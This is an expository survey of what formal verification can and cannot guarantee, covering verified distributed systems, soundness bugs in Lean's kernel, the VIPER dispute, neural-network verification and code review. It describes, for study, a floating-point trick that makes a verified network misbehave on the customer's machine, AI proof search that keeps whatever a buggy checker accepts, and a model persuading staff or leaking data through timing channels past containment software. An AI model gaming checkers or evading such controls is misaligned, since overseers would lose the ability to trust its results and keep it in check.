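Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate several computers, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Their toolkit for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

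Yang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in compilers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code, including CompCert. But CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof did not cover. The other compilers had many bugs in the stage that optimises programs, whereas the researchers found none in CompCert's proved optimiser. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could no longer make its development version produce wrong code.

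The bug counts in these studies are hard to compare because, as Donaldson points out, what testers find depends partly on how much a system has already been tested. The location of the bugs is more informative, especially for CompCert. Random programs pass through every stage of a compiler, so Csmith had many chances to expose errors in the proved parts. Neither study can show that those parts are free of bugs, but both suggest that testers should concentrate on the boundary.

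A team that publishes its assumptions helps testers find what the proofs don't cover. The seL4 project lists what its proofs assume to be correct, including the hardware, the code that starts the machine, a small amount of assembly code and the management of the processor's caches. The proofs also assume that devices that can write directly to memory are either switched off or trustworthy. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the seL4 team tests code that the proofs only make assumptions about, and kernel configurations that nobody has verified. The team also tests the proved code, to measure its speed and to confirm that it offers programmers what the team intended.

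### Bugs in the proof checker

People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle's creator, Paulson. In 2026, such bugs were found in Lean more quickly than before.

On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A hostile program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to make the kernel accept a false theorem. Such a program already had simpler ways to do this, and the bug did not affect Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

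Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, a separate kernel that another programmer had written in Rust, accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that Lean's kernel dropped some parameters without checking them when it processed certain definitions that nest one data type inside another. A proof could put a meaningless expression in place of those parameters and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

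nanoda did check those parameters, but it had an unrelated bug of its own: it failed to check the name of a type in another kind of expression. The false proof contained an expression that Lean never inspected and that nanoda wrongly accepted. Somebody else had reported nanoda's bug, and its developer had fixed it a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Once Kiran Gopinathan had reduced the problem to a short example, Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

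This case weakens the argument that two kernels are safe because they are unlikely to share a bug. A false proof can get past both if each has a different bug and someone exploits the two together. That is still much harder than getting one past a single kernel, provided the programmers worked independently. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. Slides from Lean (2026) list four kernels and describe a public site where anyone can submit another, so that disagreements between kernels can expose bugs.

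On 10 August, Lean (2026) published a longer list, which adds three soundness bugs and one possible one to the two from July. One of the three could have misled people who used Comparator without a separate kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another way to be misled. This time the fault was in the function Lean uses to cut pieces out of text, not in the kernel. The security company found the fault and exploited it to make a very short "proof" of the theorem appear with the blue ticks that mark a checked proof.

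A mathematician is unlikely to trigger these bugs by accident. The Collatz proof, for instance, had to send a definition straight to the kernel because Lean's ordinary input stage would have rejected it. AI-written proofs increase the risk, since a model that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts might find such a bug without anyone intending it. We can therefore rely on a checked proof from an untrustworthy author only if the checker can withstand a determined search for its weaknesses.

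### The VIPER dispute

Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill people. They intended from the start to verify it formally. They described it at several levels, from an overall specification down to individual logic gates, so that people could check each level against the one above it.

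| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification to a more detailed model of the processor's steps | Machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn |
| That model to a block model of the chip's main parts | Further machine-checked work by Cohn, incomplete in some points about computer arithmetic |
| Block model to logic gates | The designers' own method, which relied heavily on human care, and later an automatic analyser |
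| Logic gates to the manufactured chip | No proof is possible |

Cohn (1987), in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, covered only the first row, as its subtitle, "the first level", indicates. Cohn (1988), in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, went one level further. *Formal modeling and verification of microprocessors* reports that for this she had to write the formal version of the block model herself, from the designers' informal descriptions. Her proof therefore could not show that she had understood those descriptions correctly.

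The publicity for VIPER was less careful and presented the chip's design as proved. In response, Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) set out which aspects of hardware and software can be verified and contrasted them with others' claims. Paulson considers this a better criticism of exaggerated claims than Fetzer's. Outside specialists who reviewed the project later concluded that its formal verification was never complete.

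The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the lawsuit that followed in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to sell VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof had misrepresented the chip and caused it to lose money. The ministry contested the case. Part of the disagreement was about what "proof" means. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, warned against reserving the word for formal derivations, because most of mathematics would then count as unproved. But a customer who reads that a chip has a proved design may well expect more than careful argument supported by tests. Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so the court never ruled on it.

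The company complained about what people had said of the VIPER chip, so the dispute could arise without anyone showing that the chip gave a wrong answer. A precise statement of which levels had machine-checked proofs could have prevented much of the dispute.

### What reduces these risks

People are more likely to notice a mistake in a short specification. One example, from Lean's slides, is a verified compression program. According to its theorem, compressing any data within the chosen size limit and then decompressing the result returns the original. Most programmers could understand this in a minute. They might also notice that two programs that copy their input would meet the same requirement without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when the decompressor receives a damaged file.

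A short statement can be hard to review if it depends on unfamiliar definitions. Kallel and El Louadi measured ten machine-checked results that OpenAI published in August 2026, one of which led to a dispute about whether its formal statement meant what it should. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, while the statements, which OpenAI put in separate files, take up only 55.6 kilobytes. But the statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own, and a reviewer has to compare each one with its usual meaning. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using definitions from the shared mathematical library wherever possible, because many people have already examined them.

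It also helps to test a specification before anyone spends months on a proof. For the input [3, 1, 2], the careless specification of sorting correctly accepts the output [1, 2, 3] and rejects [2, 1, 3], but it also accepts the empty list, which reveals the mistake. We could also try to prove something that should follow from the specification, such as that the output is as long as the input. Some researchers now use automatic solvers to run such tests on specifications written by language models. These tests can miss mistakes too, and they work best when someone thinks of incorrect outputs that the specification should reject.

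Finally, a report of a proof should name the person who compared the specification with what people wanted. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals require such a review for formalised results and record who did it. They also want anyone who announces a machine-generated discovery to report the reviewer's qualifications, the hours spent on the review and any definitions that don't come from a shared library. OpenAI's records describe the August results as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system reviewed them. A named expert can still be wrong, as Flyspeck showed, but others then know whom to ask and what that person examined. A similar record for VIPER could have shown buyers that Cohn had checked two of the steps, that her second proof was incomplete and that she had worked partly from informal descriptions.

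## Can a trained neural network be verified?

Engineers can prove some things about trained neural networks, but seldom what users most want to know, because nobody can write that down as a specification. In principle, the network itself is an easy program to reason about. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called *weights* or *parameters*, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the new values to the next layer. A basic network has no loops, so a proof needs no invariant and every run ends.

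### No formula for a pedestrian

Two short conditions were enough to specify sorting, but it is much harder to specify a network that recognises pedestrians from a car. The network's input is a list of thousands of numbers, the brightness values of an image. A specification would have to state, in terms of these numbers, which images show a pedestrian, including people with umbrellas, in wheelchairs or half hidden behind a van. Nobody knows how to write such a formula. With one, engineers could run it on the camera's images and would hardly need the network. Because they don't have one, they train a network on many labelled examples.

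Honesty is even harder to specify. An answer's honesty depends on what the model treats as true and on how a reader will understand the words, and nobody can calculate either from the text alone. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, concede a similar difficulty with harmfulness, which they say has no complete formal specification.

The problem is milder when the inputs are physical measurements. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, and the designers could write ten properties for the networks to satisfy. Other networks in the competition estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and people can require that the estimate stay within a certain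 range for certain sensor readings. Others predict the flows in a power grid, and people can require that the predicted flows respect the limits of the power lines. For images and language, researchers have had to settle for a different kind of property.

### Local robustness

The usual substitute is *local robustness*. Take one input x, such as a photograph, and a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if every input within ε of x receives the same label as x:

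for every x′, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i, then label(x′) = label(x).

This formula compares the network's answers with one another, without referring to pedestrians, so nobody has to define a correct answer. To prove it, a verifier usually shows that, throughout the region, the network's score for the label of x is at least as high as its score for every other label.

A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 collection, which researchers often use for such tests, consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε = 1/255, each number can stay the same or move up or down by one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Even if we count only whole steps, there are about 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

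However, a network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust at every x and for every ε. It meets the specification in the same way as the sorting program that returned nothing. Researchers therefore also report how often a network is right. Ladner and colleagues report that one network, which Kaulen trained to be provably robust, labelled 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 66.0 per cent of the images were both correctly labelled and provably robust at ε = 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

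The region around x is also small compared with the changes that matter on a road. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of brightness values change by far more than 8/255. One way to cover larger changes is to put a second network in front of the classifier. In one benchmark, a generating network takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control its slant, and the verifier examines all the slanted images that this network can produce. The proof assumes that these images include the slants found in real handwriting, which depends on the generator.

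### Bound propagation

Most verifiers rely on *bound propagation*. They start with a range for each input and work layer by layer, calculating a range for each neuron that contains every value it can take. If every value in the output range satisfies the property, so does the network. The general name for this approach is *abstract interpretation*. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states that it is sound as long as the calculated region includes every possible value, even if it also includes impossible ones.

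Neural networks commonly use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then y is always 0, but suppose we want to prove only that y ≤ 0.1.

The simplest kind of bound propagation records a range for each neuron but not how the neurons are related. Each ReLU is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the computed difference ranges from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. To reach 0.2, x would have to be 0.6 in the first term and 0.4 in the second. The proof fails although the claim is true, so a sound tool returns "unknown" at this point.

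It can try again after splitting the range of x at 0.5:

| Range of x | Range of each ReLU | Calculated range of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

Every x is in one of the two halves, so y ≤ 0.1. Proving a tighter bound takes more pieces. A proof that y ≤ 0.01 would take 20, and no number of pieces would prove that y is exactly 0. The number of pieces also rises steeply with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of all 3,072 values in a small image gives so many boxes that the number has 925 digits.

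A better method is to keep more information about each neuron. When x is between 0.4 and 0.6, ReLU(x) is simply x, so a tool that carries the formula forward instead of the range gets x − x = 0. This no longer works if the range includes 0, where the graph of ReLU bends. The tool can then enclose the graph between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is always between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. When the tool subtracts one ReLU from the other, the x/2 cancels and y is between −1/2 and 1/2, whereas plain ranges would give −1 to 1. If the tool also splits the range at 0, ReLU is a straight line on each side, and the answer is exact.

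The most successful tools combine these ideas in a method called *branch and bound*. They start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose. They often split on a neuron instead of an input, with one case in which the neuron's sum is negative and another in which it is positive. Splitting until no bends are left gives an exact result, but k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, so if the bounds left all 300 undecided, there could be up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

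### Why exact methods can be slow

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general verification problem is NP-hard, citing a proof from 2017. One of the competition's benchmarks, which Edoardo Manino created by turning logic puzzles into networks, shows where the difficulty comes from.

Suppose a puzzle has variables a, b and c, each of which is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and contains the requirement "a or b or not c". The requirement fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A single neuron can detect this case, because ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 for those values and 0 for all others. If a network has one such neuron for each requirement, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all of these neurons output 0. (Manino's networks need extra neurons to rule out inputs such as 0.5.) A tool that could quickly check every network for such an input could quickly solve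 every puzzle of this kind. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for a fast general method, but every method they know takes exponential time on some puzzles.

This describes the worst case. Manino's puzzles have up to 100 variables, or about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but in 2026 four tools solved all 100 puzzles within the time limit. Even so, developers of tools for large networks usually give up completeness, letting the tool sometimes return "unknown" so that it can finish in a reasonable time without accepting false claims.

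### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and 11 teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and scored zero for answering "unknown".

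The main track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or about 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varied:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about turning advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
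| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for a region around a sentence and its paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in some or all input values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
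| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their tasks unsolved. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than ReLU. Some tasks in the VGG16 benchmark changed only a single pixel. The designers of the transformer benchmark had already simplified its networks to two or three layers. They had also removed the tasks that an older method could solve easily, so the table does not show what share of all images the tools could handle.

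No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 traffic-sign tasks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them. A counterexample is often more useful to an engineer than a proof, because it is an image that the network gets wrong.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks and gave no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Unlike a proof assistant, the competition has no kernel to check a tool's answers. When a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers count the answer as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

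This rule can reward unproved answers. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. Its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the tool received full marks on a benchmark of aircraft taxiing controllers, including credit for 59 properties it had "verified". On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties held and took first place, although α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten wrong answers.

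Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer blamed on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. To catch false proofs, the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, received eight penalties on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove most of the need to trust the tools.

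### Proofs about real numbers

A sound proof can still fail on the computer that runs the network. Most verifiers model the network as calculating with real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision, the 64-bit format. Working from left to right, a computer that rounds down gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, because it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. It gets 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. In real arithmetic, both expressions equal 1.

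Rounding can break even simple properties. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases in exact arithmetic as its input grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for an already trained network.

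Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently on different machines. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, the 32-bit format. An attacker can hide a few neurons that calculate this sum and use the result as a switch. If the result is 1 in the verifier but 0 on the customer's machine, the verifier checks a network that behaves correctly, while the customer's copy gives wrong labels. The switch can also depend on the order of additions, which may vary between runs on a graphics processor. All the verifiers the researchers tested were vulnerable.

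Using more digits in the verifier's calculations would not solve this, because it would only make the verifier's description of the ideal network more accurate, not its description of the customer's network. The verifier has to account for how the customer's machine rounds and the order in which it adds. The researchers mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution.

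Rounding errors are less of a concern when the developer is honest, because ordinary ones are tiny and matter mainly when an input is close to the boundary between two labels. The competition's organisers still have to deal with these cases. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only if they allow an error of up to 0.0001 in the network's output earns full points but doesn't count against tools that gave the opposite answer, so two tools that contradict each other can both receive full points.

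### How far do proofs reach into language models?

Verification has covered only small parts of old language models. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) presents a method for single *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that calculate how much each earlier word, or part of a word, should influence the current one. The method bounds how far one head's output can move when the numbers that represent the words change slightly. Across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from linear bound propagation.

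Ataei also explains why attention is hard to verify. An attention head multiplies a *query*, which comes from the current word, with a *key* from each earlier word to compare them. A computer can find the exact worst case quickly if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two words, if both the query and the keys can vary. Methods that bound one operation at a time also lose precision, as in the ReLU example, because they add up worst cases that cannot all occur together.

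Researchers have begun to pass such bounds from one layer to the next. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about attention patterns in the second layer of GPT-2. For changes of up to 0.001, its method settled one kind of question in 47.9 per cent of 480 cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for linear bound propagation. The proofs do not cover the ten later layers or show that the model's answers are true or safe.

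Wadhwa and colleagues' tool, BEAVER, calculates bounds on the probability that a checking program will accept a language model's complete answer to one fixed prompt. It derives them from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, without examining the model's internals.

Suppose that after a few steps BEAVER has found complete answers that pass the check, with a total probability of 0.5, and others that fail, with a total of 0.2. The remaining 0.3 belongs to unfinished answers. The probability of passing is therefore between 0.5, if all of these fail, and 0.8, if they all pass. BEAVER then extends the most probable unfinished answer. If 0.1 of the remaining 0.3 is found to pass, 0.15 is found to fail and 0.05 is still unfinished, the bounds narrow to 0.6 and 0.65. The user can stop at any time and the bounds will be valid.

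BEAVER works on much larger models than the other methods. Wadhwa and colleagues used it to test five models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same amount of computation, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random sampling, which rarely finds improbable answers.

But each result covers a single prompt, and people can type any number of others. BEAVER partly makes up for this by drawing prompts at random from a chosen collection, which gives a statistical estimate for that collection. The number of possible answers also grows exponentially with their length, so the bounds for long answers are likely to be wide. The specification is whatever the checking program accepts. For toxicity, that program may be another trained model, in which case BEAVER bounds the probability that the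 model accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is actually toxic.

None of these methods can prove that a current language model will behave well whatever its users type, which is one reason developers depend on evaluations and audits.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proofs, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". Hatfield-Dodds (2024) summarises its three parts in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must not happen there, and a *verifier* proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

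For example, an AI system might control the gates of a reservoir where the water is 90 metres deep and the dam is 100 metres high. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 2 metres a day while the gates are shut. The safety specification is that water must never flow over the dam. If the system plans to keep the gates shut for four days, the verifier can prove that the water will reach 98 metres at most, and approves the plan. It rejects a plan for six days, because the water could reach 102 metres. The verifier doesn't have to examine the weights of the network that made the plans, so this approach can avoid the difficulties of bound propagation.

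If an unusual storm raised the water by 3 metres a day, it would reach 102 metres after four days. The proof would still be valid, but the world model it relied on would be wrong about how fast the water can rise.

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model is accurate enough. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing programs, and says that he likes formal verification but has seen many papers exaggerate what it can do. He would prefer researchers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. As an example, he cites a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he estimates, not very seriously, that such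 a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

He also objects that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. That was largely right in 2024 and still is, except for narrow results such as BEAVER's. But the objection applies only to proofs about the weights. The reservoir's verifier checks plans, so it could work with a model of any size.

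Supporters of the proposal reply that engineers can design a system from the start so that its safety is provable, just as a programmer can write loops with invariants in mind, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. They also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and the progress in AI-written proofs since 2025 has confirmed this. As for the world model, they argue that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter and engineers have reliable mathematical models of bridges, circuits and fluids.

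This last argument is weaker than it looks, because knowing the fundamental laws doesn't let anyone calculate their consequences for a living cell or a city. Engineers' models work because people have tested them in the conditions where they use them, and a storm or a new kind of organism may fall outside those conditions. A proof about a design also doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design, which was Fetzer's point about programs.

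Writing the safety specification can be just as difficult. An AI agent might send only ordinary, permitted requests to other companies' computers, yet some sequence of those requests might trigger an undiscovered fault. To prove that the agent will never cause such harm, the verifier would need a description of every computer the agent can reach, including its faults. We could forbid the agent to contact anything, but then it would be of little use.

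The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with well-understood surroundings and a short list of possible disasters, such as a reservoir or a power grid, and least convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

### Verifying the software around a model

Some researchers who apply formal methods to AI security would rather verify the ordinary software around a large network, because they don't expect to prove anything useful about the network itself. This software includes the programs that isolate a model from other computers, check its permissions and encrypt its connections. People can write specifications for such software, and seL4 shows that proofs about it are possible. A verified program could also control the model's access to the outside world, running code the model writes only if the code comes with a proof that it meets a specification chosen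 by people.

Verified software would protect against some failures whatever the model's intentions. It would not stop a model from persuading an employee to do something harmful, or from sending information through a channel that the specification does not cover, such as the timing of its messages. Supporters of this approach accept these limits and regard verified software as one layer of protection among several.

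Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI models safe. He doubts that explicit programs can compete with trained networks at the tasks networks do best. He also thinks restricting AI to being a tool would not last, because anyone can repeatedly ask the tool what to do next, in a loop.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach based on world models. The agency's support for Keystone, with its verified server software, fits the narrower aim better.

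## How well do experts find faults by reading code?

Experts find a large share of a program's faults by reading its code, but they differ greatly in which faults they notice, and some faults have survived for decades in code that anyone could read. Most software still depends on expert reading because few programs have been proved correct, and even a proved program has a specification that somebody must read.

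### What a review asks of the reader

The strictest form of review is the *inspection*, which Fagan (1976) described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, drawing on his experience at IBM. An inspection team has about four members: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a moderator, who runs the meeting and preferably comes from an unrelated project. Each member first studies the material alone, using a checklist of common errors, such as testing for X = OFF when the program should test for X = ON. At the meeting, one member explains the program in their own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others look for errors.

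The team notes each error but does not discuss how to fix it unless the answer is obvious, because Fagan thought teams work best with one objective at a time. The moderator writes a report within a day and later checks that the programmer has dealt with everything in it. If the repairs change more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again. For systems software, Fagan expected a team to cover about 150 lines of code an hour, and he limited sessions to two hours because people find fewer errors after that.

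His sample report lists an ordinary programming error, a name-checking routine that ran one time too few. It also notes that the design should allow for a full stop in a surname. A program that followed the design perfectly would still have rejected a customer called St. John, so the inspectors had done some validation as well as verification.

Meetings like this are hard to arrange. A typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch could need about 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more people. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) recounts that Votta recommended a meeting of only the author and one reviewer because meetings were hard to schedule. Most teams now do without the meeting. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code, and a colleague reads the changed lines, writes comments and approves the change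 or asks for another version. This takes much less time, but the colleague sees mainly what has changed, so a fault that depends on code elsewhere is easy to miss.

A security auditor reads a whole program, or an important part of it, looking for anything an attacker could exploit. An ordinary reviewer of a login page might check that the right password lets a user in. An auditor would also check what happens if someone enters a million characters or a fragment of a database command.

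Sometimes an independent body reviews a product on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives the example of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. No buyer can fully understand a complex product, so such schemes provide evidence from a third party instead. Independent reviewers have a fresh view of the program and less reason to excuse its faults, although a colleague who had no part in the work also has a fresh view.

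### What the experiments found

Fagan's best-known figures come from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 lines in 1975. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines, and later testing found another 8 per thousand. Acceptance tests and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspections had caught 82 per cent of the known errors. The project also took 46.5 programmer-days instead of the predicted 62. In one systems programming case, design and code inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

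These percentages leave out errors that nobody found. If the Aetna program had another 10 errors per thousand lines that caused no trouble in the first six months, the inspections caught 38 out of 56, or 68 per cent. Fagan was also promoting the method he was measuring, though he warned that his figures did not represent every situation.

Later researchers compared inspection with other methods. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 highly experienced professionals searched a small program for errors, using seven methods. Reading the code in a group was as effective as the methods that used a computer. The best results came from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. In another controlled study, by Victor Basili, reading code worked better than two kinds of testing, although the participants believed the opposite.

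Reviewers' success in working separately raises doubts about the value of the meeting. Fagan believed that reviewers find most errors in the meeting rather than while preparing. But Votta found that only about 5 per cent of defects in 50 industrial design inspections were first found in the meeting, while Watts Humphrey put the share at about 25 per cent. Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Fagan told reviewers to study the program beforehand and look for errors in the meeting, whereas many later teams looked for errors beforehand and met to collect them.

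*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* covers 88 inspections of a compiler that professional developers were building at Lucent. For each inspection, the researchers used either one or two teams and randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Teams of four found no more faults than teams of two, but single reviewers found fewer.

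Security flaws are harder to find, because a program can do everything its users expect and still be open to attack. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. Nobody found all seven. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, describes the reviewers' effectiveness as low overall and very uneven. Neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. The reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may simply have been more willing to report a suspicion.

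Reviewers can also miss a flaw that they are able to recognise. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Some who missed the flaw found it on a second reading, after the researchers told them what to look for. Many others still missed it unless the code made it easy to imagine an attack. A checklist that names particular dangers may therefore help more than a general instruction to be careful.

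In everyday reviews, people spend much of their attention on things other than defects. In a 2013 study of reviewing at Microsoft, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that developers and managers gave finding defects as their main reason for it, but only about one comment in seven was about a defect. Comments about making the code tidier or clearer were about twice as common. Some of this work is routine enough for a machine. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a report that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5 per cent of reviewers' comments. But the share of comments about defects does not show what share of defects reviewers catch. If a change has only one fault and one of its seven review comments points it out, the review has caught every fault.

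### How many readers are enough?

Suppose each reader has a one-in-three chance of noticing any particular flaw, independently of the other readers. Two readers then both miss a flaw with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44 per cent, and n readers all miss it with probability (2/3)ⁿ. The last column below applies this formula to a program with seven flaws.

| Readers | Chance that someone finds a given flaw | Chance that the group finds all seven |
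|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 56% | 2% |
| 4 | 80% | 21% |
| 8 | 96% | 76% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

On these assumptions, which are too optimistic, a dozen readers would find nearly every fault. Almost no project can assign that many.

Some flaws are much harder to see than others. Suppose that each reader has a 60 per cent chance of finding an easy flaw and a 6 per cent chance of finding a hard one, and that a program has equal numbers of both. A single reader finds about a third of the flaws on average. Eight readers will almost certainly find any given easy flaw, but they have only a 39 per cent chance of finding a given hard one. On average they would find about 70 per cent of all the flaws, compared with 96 per cent if each reader had the same one-in-three chance of finding every flaw. A project would need 49 readers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a particular hard flaw.

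The readers may also have the same gaps in their knowledge. If none of them has heard of a kind of attack, the fiftieth is no more likely than the first to notice a flaw that allows it. Programmers who learned from the same books and work on the same team tend to make similar errors, so a project may gain more from one reader with a different background, or from giving each reader a different kind of flaw to look for.

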